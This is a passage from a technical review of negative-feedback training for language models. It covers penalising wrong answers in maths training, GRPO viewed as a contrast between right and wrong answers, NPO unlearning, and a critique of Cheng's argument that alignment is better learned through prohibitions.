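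Zhu and colleagues found further evidence that penalising wrong answers can be enough to bring out a skill a model already has. They used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. Before this training, it scored 94.5% on MATH with thinking on. Training on wrong answers with thinking off raised its score in that mode to 94.0%, while training on correct answers brought no improvement.

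The source of the wrong answers also matters. The plain unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper repeatedly lowered the probability of the same rejected answers, and the model ended up producing nonsense. Here the model had to produce a mistake before training could penalise it, so the penalty stopped once the mistake became rare. Even so, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. The version that also gave correct answers a small weight did not decline this way.

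### Why the two halves differ at all

Zhu and colleagues explain the results by looking at how training on a single sample changes the model's probabilities. Making one correct answer more likely also takes probability from other correct answers, while making a wrong answer less likely returns some to them.

Over all possible samples, however, the two kinds of training are identical. If $P$ is the probability that the model answers a problem correctly, their two objectives are

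$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct only}}=-P,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong only}}=1-P$$

These differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. The difference in results must therefore come from practical details of training, such as using only eight samples per problem, making several updates on each batch and averaging over answers of different lengths. The small number of samples probably has the largest effect on the variety of answers. Many correct answers never appear among the eight, and training on those that do appear makes them even more likely to appear in the next batch. When training penalises wrong answers instead, the unseen correct answers can still gain probability.

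This also makes the GRPO measurements harder to interpret. If answers are simply right or wrong, both halves of GRPO should on average raise a prompt's success rate, so one would not expect them to point in opposite directions. In the maths experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which favours the model's most likely text. Making that text more probable may also make the final model's most likely answers more probable, whether or not they are correct, and making it less probable may do the reverse. The low temperature cannot fully explain the opposition, because the other two GRPO experiments sampled at the normal temperature. But some of the opposition may come from the details of sampling and averaging rather than from exploration.

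### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers

GRPO needs no preference pairs, but *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that its objective is a contrast between successes and failures. For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers are correct, a correct answer gets a weight of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a wrong one $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying each weight by the share of answers that receive it gives the same size for both groups, so the objective for the prompt, leaving out any KL penalty, is

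$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

The scores $\bar s$ measure how much more likely the answers have become since the model sampled them, with each token's contribution capped. The factor that weights each prompt is largest, at 0.5, when the model gets the prompt right half the time. It is 0.1 at a success rate of 1%, and zero if the model always succeeds or always fails.

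GRPO therefore widens a gap between better and worse answers, as DPO does, but unlike DPO it gives every wrong answer to a prompt the same weight, even if the model assigns one of them a much higher probability than the others. The paper proposes ConSPO, a method that compares each correct answer with all the wrong ones and most heavily penalises the wrong answers that are most likely under the model. It scores answers by their average log-probability per token and adds a margin that grows during training.

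On seven maths benchmarks, a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 33.5 before training, 40.0 after GRPO and 44.4 after ConSPO. The best of the other methods tested reached 42.8. Both GRPO and ConSPO lower the probability of wrong answers, so ConSPO's gain over GRPO is evidence about how to distribute that reduction, but little evidence about whether training needs it.

### Removing an answer without supplying a better one

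Unlearning aims to make a model forget particular training examples while keeping its other abilities. There is an answer to suppress but often no preferred replacement. Gradient ascent, a common approach, directly lowers the log-likelihood of the unwanted text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this soon destroys the model's usefulness because gradient ascent, like the plain unlikelihood baseline, keeps pushing the likelihood down even when it is already very low.

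Their alternative, NPO, is the DPO loss without the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.18 once an answer is ten billion times less likely. For a 300-token answer, that requires a fall of only about 7% in each token's probability. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. This protection is lost when $\beta$ is very small, because NPO then behaves like gradient ascent.

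On TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the data without damaging the model, while methods based on NPO achieved reasonable results when forgetting half of it. The best results came from adding supervised training on the data the model was supposed to keep, so supervised training helped even when the task was to forget. Wang and colleagues found that NPO's gradient on Llama3.2-3B pointed towards the final answers throughout, but the alignment weakened almost to zero.

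### The case for learning prohibitions

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) builds on some of these results to argue more broadly that negative feedback is better suited to alignment than positive preferences are. Whether one answer is better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and many interacting qualities, but he argues that an error such as a false statement or a leaked password can be identified on its own. Each new prohibition removes some bad answers and never brings any back, so enough prohibitions should leave mostly acceptable ones. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it.

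Cheng argues for a position and reports no new experiments. He predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser answers because they can better identify what to leave out, but he supports this only with informal observations. He also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

The maths results support this argument less than they appear to. When a program marks every answer right or wrong, a list of the wrong answers also identifies the right ones, so the two kinds of feedback carry the same information. The success of negative training on maths therefore does not show that people's objections are more informative than their preferences. Objections can also depend on context, since a drug dose that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child. A judge who likes to be agreed with may mark disagreement as a fault, which would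 bring back the flattery that Cheng hopes to avoid.

Narrowing the set of allowed answers also isn't enough to make a model useful. A model that always replies "I don't know" rarely gives a prohibited answer, but Zhang and colleagues use this reply as an example of unlearning that succeeds at forgetting but ruins the model.
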